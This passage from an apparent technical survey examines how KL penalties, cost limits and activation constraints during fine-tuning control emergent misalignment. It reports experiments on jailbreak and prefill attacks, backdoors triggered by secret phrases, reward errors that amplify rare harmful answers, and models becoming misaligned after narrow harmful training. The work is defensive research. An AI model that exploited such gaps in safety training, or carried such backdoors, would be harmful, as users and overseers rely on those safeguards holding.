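where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β·ln(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x). If we put this into the objective, the terms with π0 cancel and leave

J(π) = β·ln Z(x) − β·D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimum, and any other model falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also uses this identity. Real training only approximates π*, because the same weights have to be used for every prompt.

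The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores this answer one point above all the others. The answer's probability rises to 0.03% with β = 1, to 1.5% with β = 0.2, and to 69% with β = 0.1. Only an answer with a reference probability of exactly zero would be unaffected, and the softmax function never gives exactly zero.

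Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the newly trained one and continue training. Each round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the example, two rounds at β = 0.2 raise the harmful answer's probability to 69%, although the model stays near its current reference in each round.

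### The penalty in supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from a dataset and the model writes nothing itself. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the loss as

L = L_CE(θ) + λ·D(θ, θ0),

where θ and θ0 are the current and original weights. The cross-entropy L_CE is low when the model gives high probability to each next token in the training answers. At each of these positions, the program also compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it can compute the divergence there exactly. If the developers train only a small set of added weights, they can switch these off to recover the reference model and need no second copy.

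The models can enter the divergence in either order. With the reference first, the best probability for a token at a given position is

(d + λ·π0)/(1 + λ),

where d is how often the training data continue with that token. If the data always continue with a token to which the reference model gives 1%, the optimum is 50.5% for λ = 1 and 10.9% for λ = 9. The penalty thus limits how far the model can move toward the data, which has a cost for learning that a later section examines.

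This version of the penalty compares the two models only at positions in the training text. When the model writes its own answer, even to a training prompt, it can soon reach a sequence of tokens that the penalty never covered.

### What a small divergence permits

Suppose that some event, such as a harmful answer, has probability p under the reference model and q after training. If we sort all answers into just two groups, harmful and harmless, the divergence can only fall or stay the same. So the full divergence must be at least

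q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A model can reach this minimum by multiplying the probability of each harmful answer by q/p and that of every other answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The expression is therefore exactly the smallest divergence that allows the total probability of harmful answers to rise from p to q. The table shows this value for p = 0.0001 and the equivalent for the divergence that takes the reference model as its first argument.

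| Harm after training (q) | Minimum D(π‖π0), in nats | Minimum D(π0‖π), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.0095 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.69 |

A budget of 0.036 nats permits a hundredfold increase in this harm. Raising the frequency of a harmless opening phrase from 10% to 50% takes 0.51 nats, 14 times as much. Kaczér and colleagues note more generally that the penalty does not depend on what type of behavior changes. Putting the reference model first makes the penalty weaker still against a rare harm, because that order mainly penalizes losing answers the reference model often gave.

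The bound also guarantees that a harm with an initial probability of 0.0001 stays below 1% on any prompt where D(π‖π0) is below 0.036 nats. However, developers usually monitor an average over many prompts. If the harm rises to 50% on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.0039 nats. Averaging over tokens makes the figure smaller still, since 0.036 nats over a 200-token answer is less than 0.0002 nats per token.

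Starting from a safer reference model helps only modestly. If p is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, reaching 1% takes 0.082 nats, a little more than twice as much, because the required divergence depends on the logarithm of p.

### A limit on average cost

Developers can constrain harm instead of the distance from a reference model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost c(x,y) is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

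They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. The strongly negative cost of a very safe answer can therefore offset the positive cost of a harmful one.

To enforce the limit, the program maximizes reward minus λ times cost. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under the limit. At any fixed λ, this is the earlier problem with a different reward, so with a KL penalty the optimum is proportional to

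π0(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y))/β).

In the example with β = 0.1, suppose we limit the harmful answer's probability to 1%. The multiplier then settles at about 0.54 and the probability at exactly 1%. When the reward favors harm, the model produces as much of it as the limit allows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model can also exceed the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

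Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, in three rounds, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and also rated the final model as more helpful. In the first round, Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. None of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the answers.

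A multiplier responds to the measured rate of the behavior it limits, so measurement errors change the limit it enforces. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, examined this in a model that answers questions about images. Han limited the model to helping with at most 10% of harmful requests and refusing at most 10% of harmless ones. An automatic scorer built from an open language model estimated both rates. Its average estimate of the refusal rate was 18% on answers for which the labels gave 2%. With this 16-point overestimate, meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, even though the model hardly refused anything.

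A second fault came from the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program standardizes each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes two answers to a harmful request, and the scorer estimates their probabilities of being harmful as 0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0 their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −2. The standardized rewards are 1 and −1 in both cases, so the multiplier λ has no effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) had proposed standardizing the reward and the cost separately before weighting them, which avoids this problem.

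Han adopted that remedy and used labeled answers to correct the scorer's averages. The table shows the average share of harmful answers over three runs on 1,037 adversarial prompts that Han kept out of training.

| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No limit | 8.9% |
| Limits, but the multiplier cancels out | 10.2% |
| Limits with an effective multiplier, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% |
| Limits with an effective multiplier, corrected scorer | 4.8% |

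The best version refused at most 2% of 400 harmless requests. But the 10% limit on harmful answers applied only to the training prompts. On HADES, a benchmark of attacks not used in training, harmful answers fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the limit.

Even a correctly measured average is a poor guide to rare, severe harms. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, when each model's answers are sorted from least to most costly, the new model's cost is no higher at any rank. In practice, the method requires only that the cost reductions, added up over the ranks where costs fell, reach a set total. This sum ignores ranks where costs rose, so the worst answers could become worse while the constraint holds. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore assumes that costs don't rise at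 any rank. The method can also give the most costly ranks more weight.

On a model with 3 billion weights, five of the seven weightings tested gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, according to the cost model used in training. The version that counts only the highest-cost ranks reached 97%, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but its answers were less helpful. On prompts from HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated this version's answers as less harmful in 28.6% of cases, Safe RLHF's as less harmful in 24.9%, and the rest as ties. This 3.7-point difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

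*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the average limit but tests the finished model on held-out data, and accepts the model only if it passes with high statistical confidence.

### A penalty on a few tokens

A KL penalty can also target the tokens that matter most for safety. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found that a penalty over the whole vocabulary was either too weak to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning or so strong that it hindered the new task.

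To choose the tokens, they gave harmful questions to a safety-trained model and had it write its usual safe answers. At each position in these answers, they compared the model's token probabilities with those of the same model before safety training. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average. These include "I", "cannot", "provide", "assistant" and the comma.

They then tested whether these tokens affect safety. In the model without safety training, 33.5% of harmful prompts from one benchmark succeeded. Raising the scores of the 50 tokens reduced this to 0.5%, and banning the tokens increased it to 41.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

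The training loss adds to the usual cross-entropy a KL penalty over the 50 tokens alone, with more weight on tokens whose probability had risen more. Two features of this penalty affect what it restricts:

- Both models' probabilities form distributions over the 50 tokens, so each set sums to one. The penalty then depends only on the ratios between these tokens, and the model could make all 50 much less likely without increasing it. In practice, the tokens' scores stayed much closer to their original values than without the penalty.
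- The weights apply only to the reference model's probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely and have weights of 3 and 1, the penalty is lowest when the new model gives them 75% and 25%. It therefore strengthens some safety tokens as well as preserving them, which may help explain why a few models ended up safer than before fine-tuning.

The reference model itself may become less likely to refuse once it has processed a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer from a training example. Wang and colleagues therefore also mix in the reference model's predictions from a second run that leaves out the request, and give these predictions less weight later in the answer.

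They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows the results for sorting news articles by topic. Each row from the third on adds one element, and the last two columns give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded on two benchmarks.

| Training | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
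| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL on the 50 tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With token weights | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With the request left out | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With less correction later on | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

The full method restores most of the lost safety while reducing accuracy by less than one point. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens accounts for only a small part of the safety gain. The largest improvement on HarmBench came from changing the reference model's input, which lowered the share of prompts that succeeded from 51.5% to 10.5%. The method works less well on some tasks, such as school mathematics, where 29.5% of HarmBench prompts still succeeded after fine-tuning.

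Because Wang and colleagues chose the tokens from refusals, the penalty mainly preserves refusals. It is less clear whether the penalty would help prevent a model from writing insecure code or giving dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question, since a safe answer need not contain any refusal phrases.

### Prompts that the penalty did not cover

All of these methods measure outputs on the training prompts. In emergent misalignment, the harm appears on other prompts, and the loss has no term for those.

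The penalty may still affect the answers to those prompts, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty computed only on the narrow training data was quite effective against emergent misalignment. This effect depends on how the network generalizes, because the penalty places no condition on the answers to other prompts, just as the training data in the three-weight network placed no condition on the weight c.

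### Different activations behind similar outputs

Suppose two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If their final activations vary in every direction of their space, which is a mild condition, then one model's final activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A developer could then convert a linear probe on one model's final activations into a probe for the other.

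Two models can have nearly equal output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, even when no linear transformation comes close to relating their final activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing pairs of models whose divergence shrinks toward zero while their final activations stay fixed and are not linearly related.

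This is possible because the divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion, and another model swaps them. The divergence is only about 0.000014 nats, but the logarithm of each token's probability differs by 13.8 between the models, which can require a large change in the activations.

The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect in trained networks. The researchers trained a teacher network to classify images of birds and to represent attributes such as crest color in a form that a linear probe could read. They then trained student networks to match only the teacher's class probabilities.

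| Network | Correct class | Correct attribute, by linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained with KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 92% | 72% |

Guessing would identify the attribute about 3% of the time. The KL students classified birds as well as the teacher did, but a linear probe could find almost nothing of the attributes in them. Matching the scores that enter the softmax function also constrains outputs, but it preserved much more. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if the student's scores are close to the teacher's, its final activations are close to a linear transformation of the teacher's. But the student must also copy the scores for unlikely outputs, which may be mostly noise.

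A KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if it is roughly as small as the lowest probability either model assigns to any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that probability is at most 0.00001, so a divergence of 0.036 nats is far too large.

These experiments used image classifiers, and the students did not start as copies of the teacher. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the reference language model, so the activations may well change less. But the theorems cover only the final vector before the softmax. Earlier layers can still compute exactly the same outputs in different ways, as in the small network that reached an output of 6 through an activation of either 2 or 1.

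## How do constraints on activations act during training?

Two networks can produce the same output probabilities from different activations, so a developer who cares about the activations has to constrain them directly. Methods differ mainly in which activations they allow.

| Method | Activations it favors | How training applies it |
|---|---|---|
| LDIFS | Those close to the reference model's | Penalty on the squared distance |
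| Probe or latent penalty | Those on one side of a learned boundary | Penalty on the overshoot |
| Preventative steering | No fixed set | Adds a vector that developers remove after training |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Those with no component along chosen directions | Deletes that component in every computation |
| Circuit breakers | On harmful text, those at least 90 degrees away from the reference model's; on other text, those close to them | Two penalties |
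| Latent adversarial training | Any, if the answer stays safe when they shift a little | Training under the most harmful shift |

Only concept ablation enforces its condition exactly, and only while training lasts.

### Two activations that feed one output

A network with two activations is enough to show the effect of coverage. Its output is y = h1 + h2, and the weights can set h1 and h2 to any value. Both activations are 0 in the reference model. The loss on the training data, (y − 1)², pushes y toward 1.

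Suppose the developer adds a penalty λ·h1². Training then ends at h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, where the loss and the penalty are both zero. However large λ is, the output is 1, the same as without the penalty.

A penalty λ·(h1² + h2²) covers both activations. The cheapest way to reach any given y is to split it equally, which costs λy²/2. Minimizing (y − 1)² + λy²/2 gives

y = 2/(2 + λ),

which is 0.5 at λ = 2 and 0.17 at λ = 10.

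Which penalty is better depends on how the activations affect behavior on other prompts. If only h1 leads to harm there, the penalty on h1 is ideal, because the model learns the whole task through h2 and the harm never appears. If h2 leads to the same harm, the penalty on h1 does not reduce it, and a developer who monitors only h1 will not detect it. The penalty on both activations reduces the harm in either case. But at λ = 2 the model learns only half of the task, because the penalty restricts wanted and unwanted changes alike.

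Something similar happens in real models. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes editing models' weights to change their strength along one direction. Further fine-tuning brought back much of the old behavior in some runs, but no run restored more than 2% of the original strength along that direction.

### Staying close to the reference activations

LDIFS, short for ℓ2 distance in feature space, covers every direction at the layers it includes. Its loss is

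L = L_CE(θ) + λ · average of ‖x(θ) − x(θ0)‖²,

where x(θ) joins the activations from several layers into one long vector, x(θ0) is the same vector in the reference model, and the average runs over the training examples.

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) designed a constraint on activations for image models that forget other subjects when they learn a new one. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to classify satellite photographs. They then froze the model and measured how well a linear classifier could use its activations for eight other tasks, such as reading traffic signs.

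| Penalty | Satellite accuracy | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.87% | −3.75 points |
| Distance between weights | 98.20% | −0.85 points |
| LDIFS | 98.22% | +1.32 points |

The penalty on the distance between weights, which is the state constraint here if we take the weights as the state, preserved less than the penalty on activations. Two sets of weights can be far apart and compute nearly the same thing. With the activation penalty, the activations also stayed close to the originals on pictures from other datasets, although the penalty used only satellite photographs. Preserving only the last layer did not work well.

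Kaczér and colleagues adapted the loss to language models by joining the residual stream vectors at every fifth layer and every token position. The adapted loss had almost no effect on emergent misalignment in their comparison, which the next section covers.

One weakness of a squared-distance penalty is that it measures how far the activations move, regardless of how the movement affects the output. In the small network, moving from (0, 0) to (1, −1) adds a penalty of 2λ, though the output stays at 0. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) adds only 0.5λ, though the output rises to 1. A KL penalty would be larger for the second move, because it is zero when the output doesn't change.

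### Staying on one side of a direction

A developer who knows which direction matters can penalize movement along it and ignore the rest. The general form is

L = L_task(θ) + λ · average of max(0, w·x − c),

where w is a direction, x is the activation vector at some layer and token, and c is a threshold. If w·x is 5 and c is 2, the penalty is 3λ. If w·x is below 2, there is no penalty. The allowed activations fill the half of the space on one side of a flat boundary.

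A linear probe supplies both w and c, because its probability exceeds a given level exactly when w·x exceeds a corresponding threshold c. With a sparse autoencoder, a latent's value replaces w·x, and the threshold can be the same latent's value in the reference model on the same text. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does this for a set of latents. A later section examines how well this method and penalties on probes keep working as training continues.

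This is the penalty on h1 in a much larger space. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 coordinates, so one penalty limits movement along one direction and leaves 5,119 others free. Penalizing more latents restricts more directions but also makes it more likely that one of them is needed for the task.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

In preventative steering, developers push a model's activations toward an unwanted trait during training and stop once training ends.

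They need a persona vector, which is a direction that corresponds to a trait such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025. As Kaczér and colleagues describe the procedure, the model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. Another model checks that the answers show the intended trait, and the researchers discard the pairs that fail. At each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of the answers and subtract:

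e = mean activation in evil answers − mean activation in helpful answers.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

During fine-tuning, the program replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + α·e, where α sets the strength. In the small network, this amounts to adding a fixed number s to the output, so that y = h1 + h2 + s during training:

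- With s = 1, the loss is already zero at the start, and the weights learn nothing. When the developer removes s, the output is 0.
- With s = 0.5, the weights supply the other half, and the output afterwards is 0.5.
- With s = −1, the weights have to overcome the push. They learn to produce 2, and so the output afterwards is 2.

The method therefore works if the added vector supplies the trait but not the task. If y = 1 were the task itself, s = 1 would have prevented the model from learning it.

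*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) found some evidence for this explanation. Instead of a vector, it attached a small set of weights that had been trained to produce the unwanted trait and then frozen. The loss on the task data was lower from the start, which suggests the trait already accounted for part of the data and left less for the new weights to learn.

The example also predicts that steering a model away from a trait during training will strengthen the trait, and this has happened in several experiments. Samyani and colleagues, in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, fine-tuned a model on mathematics answers in Spanish, French and German. Adding a vector for Spanish during training made the finished model answer in Spanish less often, and subtracting the vector made it do so much more often. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting,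 and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Steering it away from a misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from about 24% to about 50%, while random directions of the same size did not raise it. The effect appeared in all three training runs. But when Samyani and colleagues trained a model on obviously false trivia answers, subtracting an "evil" vector did not increase misalignment.

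Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested whether a model can learn new facts without also becoming more willing to invent them. They wrote 1,000 facts from after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and turned each one into 20 short conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more on other questions. They compared two ways to bring hallucination back to its original level:

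| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector during training | 1.25 | 79% |
| Subtract the vector while the finished model runs | 2.0 | 37% |

Adding the vector during training also preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas subtracting it after training lowered that accuracy substantially. The loss of 14 points on the new facts suggests that the hallucination vector overlaps somewhat with what a model needs to output unfamiliar information.

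Tang, Murillo and colleagues found less complete suppression in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They trained three models on data full of hallucinations and added the vector at one layer, with strengths up to 3. At the highest strength, the models still scored between 70% and 95% for hallucination, but their refusals changed a great deal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful HarmBench prompts that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this drop may come from restoring refusals that were lost in training, since the hallucination data had themselves made the models far less likely to refuse.

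A vector for one trait can thus have a larger effect on another, and that side effect can be harmful. With a sycophancy vector, the share of HarmBench prompts that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences like this one may be noise, but the large drops appeared in all three models.

### Deleting directions during training

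Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted component instead of supplying it. Developers choose a few perpendicular directions of unit length, v₁, v₂ and so on. At certain layers, the program replaces each activation x with

x − (v₁·x)v₁ − (v₂·x)v₂ − …

For example, deleting the component of x = (3, 4) along the direction (1, 0) gives (0, 4). The gradient is calculated with this deletion in place, so a change along v₁ at that layer doesn't affect the loss, and training doesn't encourage one. In the small network, deleting h1 during training leaves h1 at 0 and makes h2 rise to 1. Developers then stop the deletion and use the model normally.

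Casademunt and colleagues found their directions with sparse autoencoders and with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They deleted these directions while fine-tuning models on insecure code, then tested the models without the deletion. Drake and Eberstadt report that deleting the principal components reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion weights, and that the method reduced it about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

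*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a related experiment with stronger controls. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference before any harmful fine-tuning, then deleted them at several layers while training the model on bad advice.

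| Deleted during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| The same number of random directions | 27.5% |
| The persona directions | 0.0% |

The model also stopped giving the kind of bad advice it was trained on, and its score for this narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of the drop comes from how Nadaf measured it, since a model that becomes better aligned on every question can't score well as a bad adviser. The same deletion left a benign task fully intact. The deleted directions may therefore represent recklessness in general, including the recklessness the data were meant to teach, in which case h1 is part of the task.

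Nadaf also tried to block the same directions in the weights by removing them from the gradient, so that training could not change how the matrices map inputs onto those directions. Misalignment stayed at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This may be because a matrix's output along a direction can still grow if earlier layers send it different inputs. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they don't isolate this cause, but they show that a constraint on a direction in activation space has no automatic equivalent in the weights.

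### Two methods from 2024

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training were early attempts to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both act on the activations that lead to harmful answers.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that there are endless ways to elicit a harmful answer, but that the activations involved in writing it should be similar each time. Their loss has two parts. On harmful text it is

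max(0, cos(x(θ), x(θ0))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and the reference model's. If the original is (3, 0) and the new one is (3, 3), the angle is 45 degrees and the loss is 0.71. At 90 degrees or more it is zero. On harmless text the loss is the distance ‖x(θ) − x(θ0)‖, much as in LDIFS. The harmful part has all of the weight at first, and by the end of training the two parts have equal weight.

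They applied this at layers 10 and 20 of two small models. Llama-3-8B would normally refuse harmful requests, which would produce the activations of a refusal, so they left out the requests and had it process only the harmful answers. The harmless set included ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3-8B, extra examples of refusals.

They then tested the models with harmful requests from HarmBench, both plain and under nine kinds of attack. The table gives the average share of these requests that succeeded. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

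| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, trained against one kind of attack | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

The training had not included these attacks. However, Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the trained one. They tested only conversations with a single request. An attack that optimized the input vectors directly still succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

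The loss penalizes certain activations during harmful answers but doesn't set a target for what should replace them. In practice, the activations often changed direction and grew much larger in norm, and the text could become incoherent. This suits a developer who wants the model to stop producing harmful answers, but it doesn't train the model to give better ones.

Latent adversarial training puts no limit on the activations themselves. It requires a safe answer even when something disturbs them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used examples that pair a prompt with a harmful answer and a harmless one. Each training step has two stages:

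1. With the weights fixed, the program searches for a shift δ of the activations, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
2. With δ in place, it changes the weights to make the harmless answer more likely.

This is the training counterpart of the robust sets in control theory, which must hold under every disturbance within given bounds, and it also requires a safety margin. Suppose answers in the small network are harmful when y exceeds 1, and δ can have a length of up to 0.5. Shifting h1 and h2 equally by the full length raises y by 0.71, so the model has to keep y below 0.29 to be safe, unless it also makes y less sensitive to h1 and h2. However, the search may miss the worst shift, so success in training doesn't establish that every shift within the limit is safe.

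Sheshadri and colleagues applied the shifts at four evenly spaced layers, and only at the tokens of the prompt. They tested three uses:

- **Jailbreaks.** One attack writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. It succeeded 48.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% when they also shifted the input vectors and the activations during training. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.
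- **Backdoors.** Five models had been trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. Ordinary preference training without knowledge of the phrase did little, and made one backdoor stronger. With the shifts it was much more successful on all five.
- **Unlearning.** They made models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples. On average this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance, or 59.9% if the unlearning had used the shifts.

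The last result is the least encouraging because if two examples can restore more than half of what a model has supposedly forgotten, most of the knowledge was probably still there. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized that their method removes the underlying mechanisms, which their results support but don't confirm. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

### Why the direction must cause the behavior

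Most of these methods depend on a direction found by comparing activations, but such a comparison can only show that the direction accompanies a behavior. Suppose the small network has a third activation, h3, that always equals h1 in the reference model but that no later computation uses. A probe on h3 predicts harm as well as a probe on h1 does. But if h3 is penalized, training will set h3 to zero and keep h1, which leaves the output unchanged.

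Researchers therefore test directions by intervening on them. In a common test, described in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), they add each candidate direction to the residual stream and find the strength that produces the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. *BLOCK-EM* starts with the latents that change most during harmful fine-tuning and also uses interventions to separate those that cause the behavior from those that only occur with it. Nadaf added the persona directions to a model that had no harmful fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

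A direction can pass this test and still be only one of several causes. When Nadaf deleted the persona directions from an already misaligned model, only about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Similarly, Drake and Eberstadt cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10% by removing a single direction. In both cases, either some of the misalignment had another cause or the deletion was incomplete.

The test also concerns a finished model, and the effect during training can differ. Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction that produces misalignment in a running model does not instill it when added during training. The example with s = 1 would predict this, since the weights have less to learn when the added direction already supplies the trait.

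### Why layer and token position matter

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can restore what a constraint removed. If a program deletes the component along v at layer 16, the MLP at layer 17 can write a new one, and the output may depend on it. If the constraint is applied at a late layer instead, earlier layers may already have passed the information to other tokens through attention, or converted it into a form that no longer lies along v.

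The choice of layer may partly explain why steering results differ so much. Chen and Arditi added the hallucination vector at every layer, and a strength of 1.25 returned Qwen2.5-7B to its original level of hallucination. Tang and colleagues added it only at layer 16, and a strength of 3 still left most of the trait in the same model. The two studies also used different training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the layer contributed.

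A constraint acts only on the tokens where the training code applies it. Persona vectors are computed from activations averaged over the answer's tokens, circuit breakers use tokens from harmful answers, and latent adversarial training shifts activations only at the prompt's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues restricted the shifts to the prompt because the search for δ and the weight update use different answers to the same prompt, so they share only the prompt's tokens.

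A direction that represents a concept at one token position may represent something else at another. For example, a toxicity probe fitted to the last token of a finished comment may not be accurate halfway through a sentence. Averaging over tokens, like averaging over prompts, can hide a violation, and a change in a single token may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

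## Can a model still learn its task under each constraint?

In training, the state is the model's weights, and a constraint is feasible if at least one setting of those weights satisfies the constraint and lets the model do the task.

Whether a model can still learn its task can depend on the kind of constraint. Suppose the network with three weights, which computes b·a·v + c·w, is trained only on data with v = 1 and w = 0. The reference model has a = 2 and b = 2, so its output is 4, but the task requires an output of 6. A constraint that holds the activation a·v at 2 is feasible, because a = 2 and b = 3 gives 6. A constraint that keeps the output within 1 of the reference model's is infeasible, because the output can't exceed 5. But if the developers freeze b and train only a, the activation constraint becomes infeasible too. Training only a small set of added weights, as developers often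 do, can have the same effect.

Some requirements are impossible for any language model to meet. Softmax gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so no model can completely rule out invalid answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every standard model is therefore infinitely far, in KL divergence, from a model that gives only valid answers.

A penalty does not rule out any model, but the model that best balances the penalty against task performance may still do the task badly. Finding one model that does the task well and satisfies the constraint proves that the constraint is feasible. Training can miss such a model even when one exists, so a failed run does not prove that the constraint is infeasible.

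### Narrow harmful tasks

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four datasets: code with hidden security holes, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They compared five interventions:

- a KL penalty;
- LDIFS, which penalizes distance from the reference activations;
- preventative steering with an "evil" persona vector;
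- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is evil and malicious;
- interleaving, which mixes ordinary examples into the harmful data.

They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. They also asked 30 held-out questions from the same field as the training data. A high share of misaligned answers to these questions means the model learned what the data teach.

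The table shows the results for the smaller model and the medical data.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08% | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| No intervention | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% |
| LDIFS | 20.21% | 11.08% | 51.27% |
| Persona steering | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
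| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |
| Interleaving, selected data | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |

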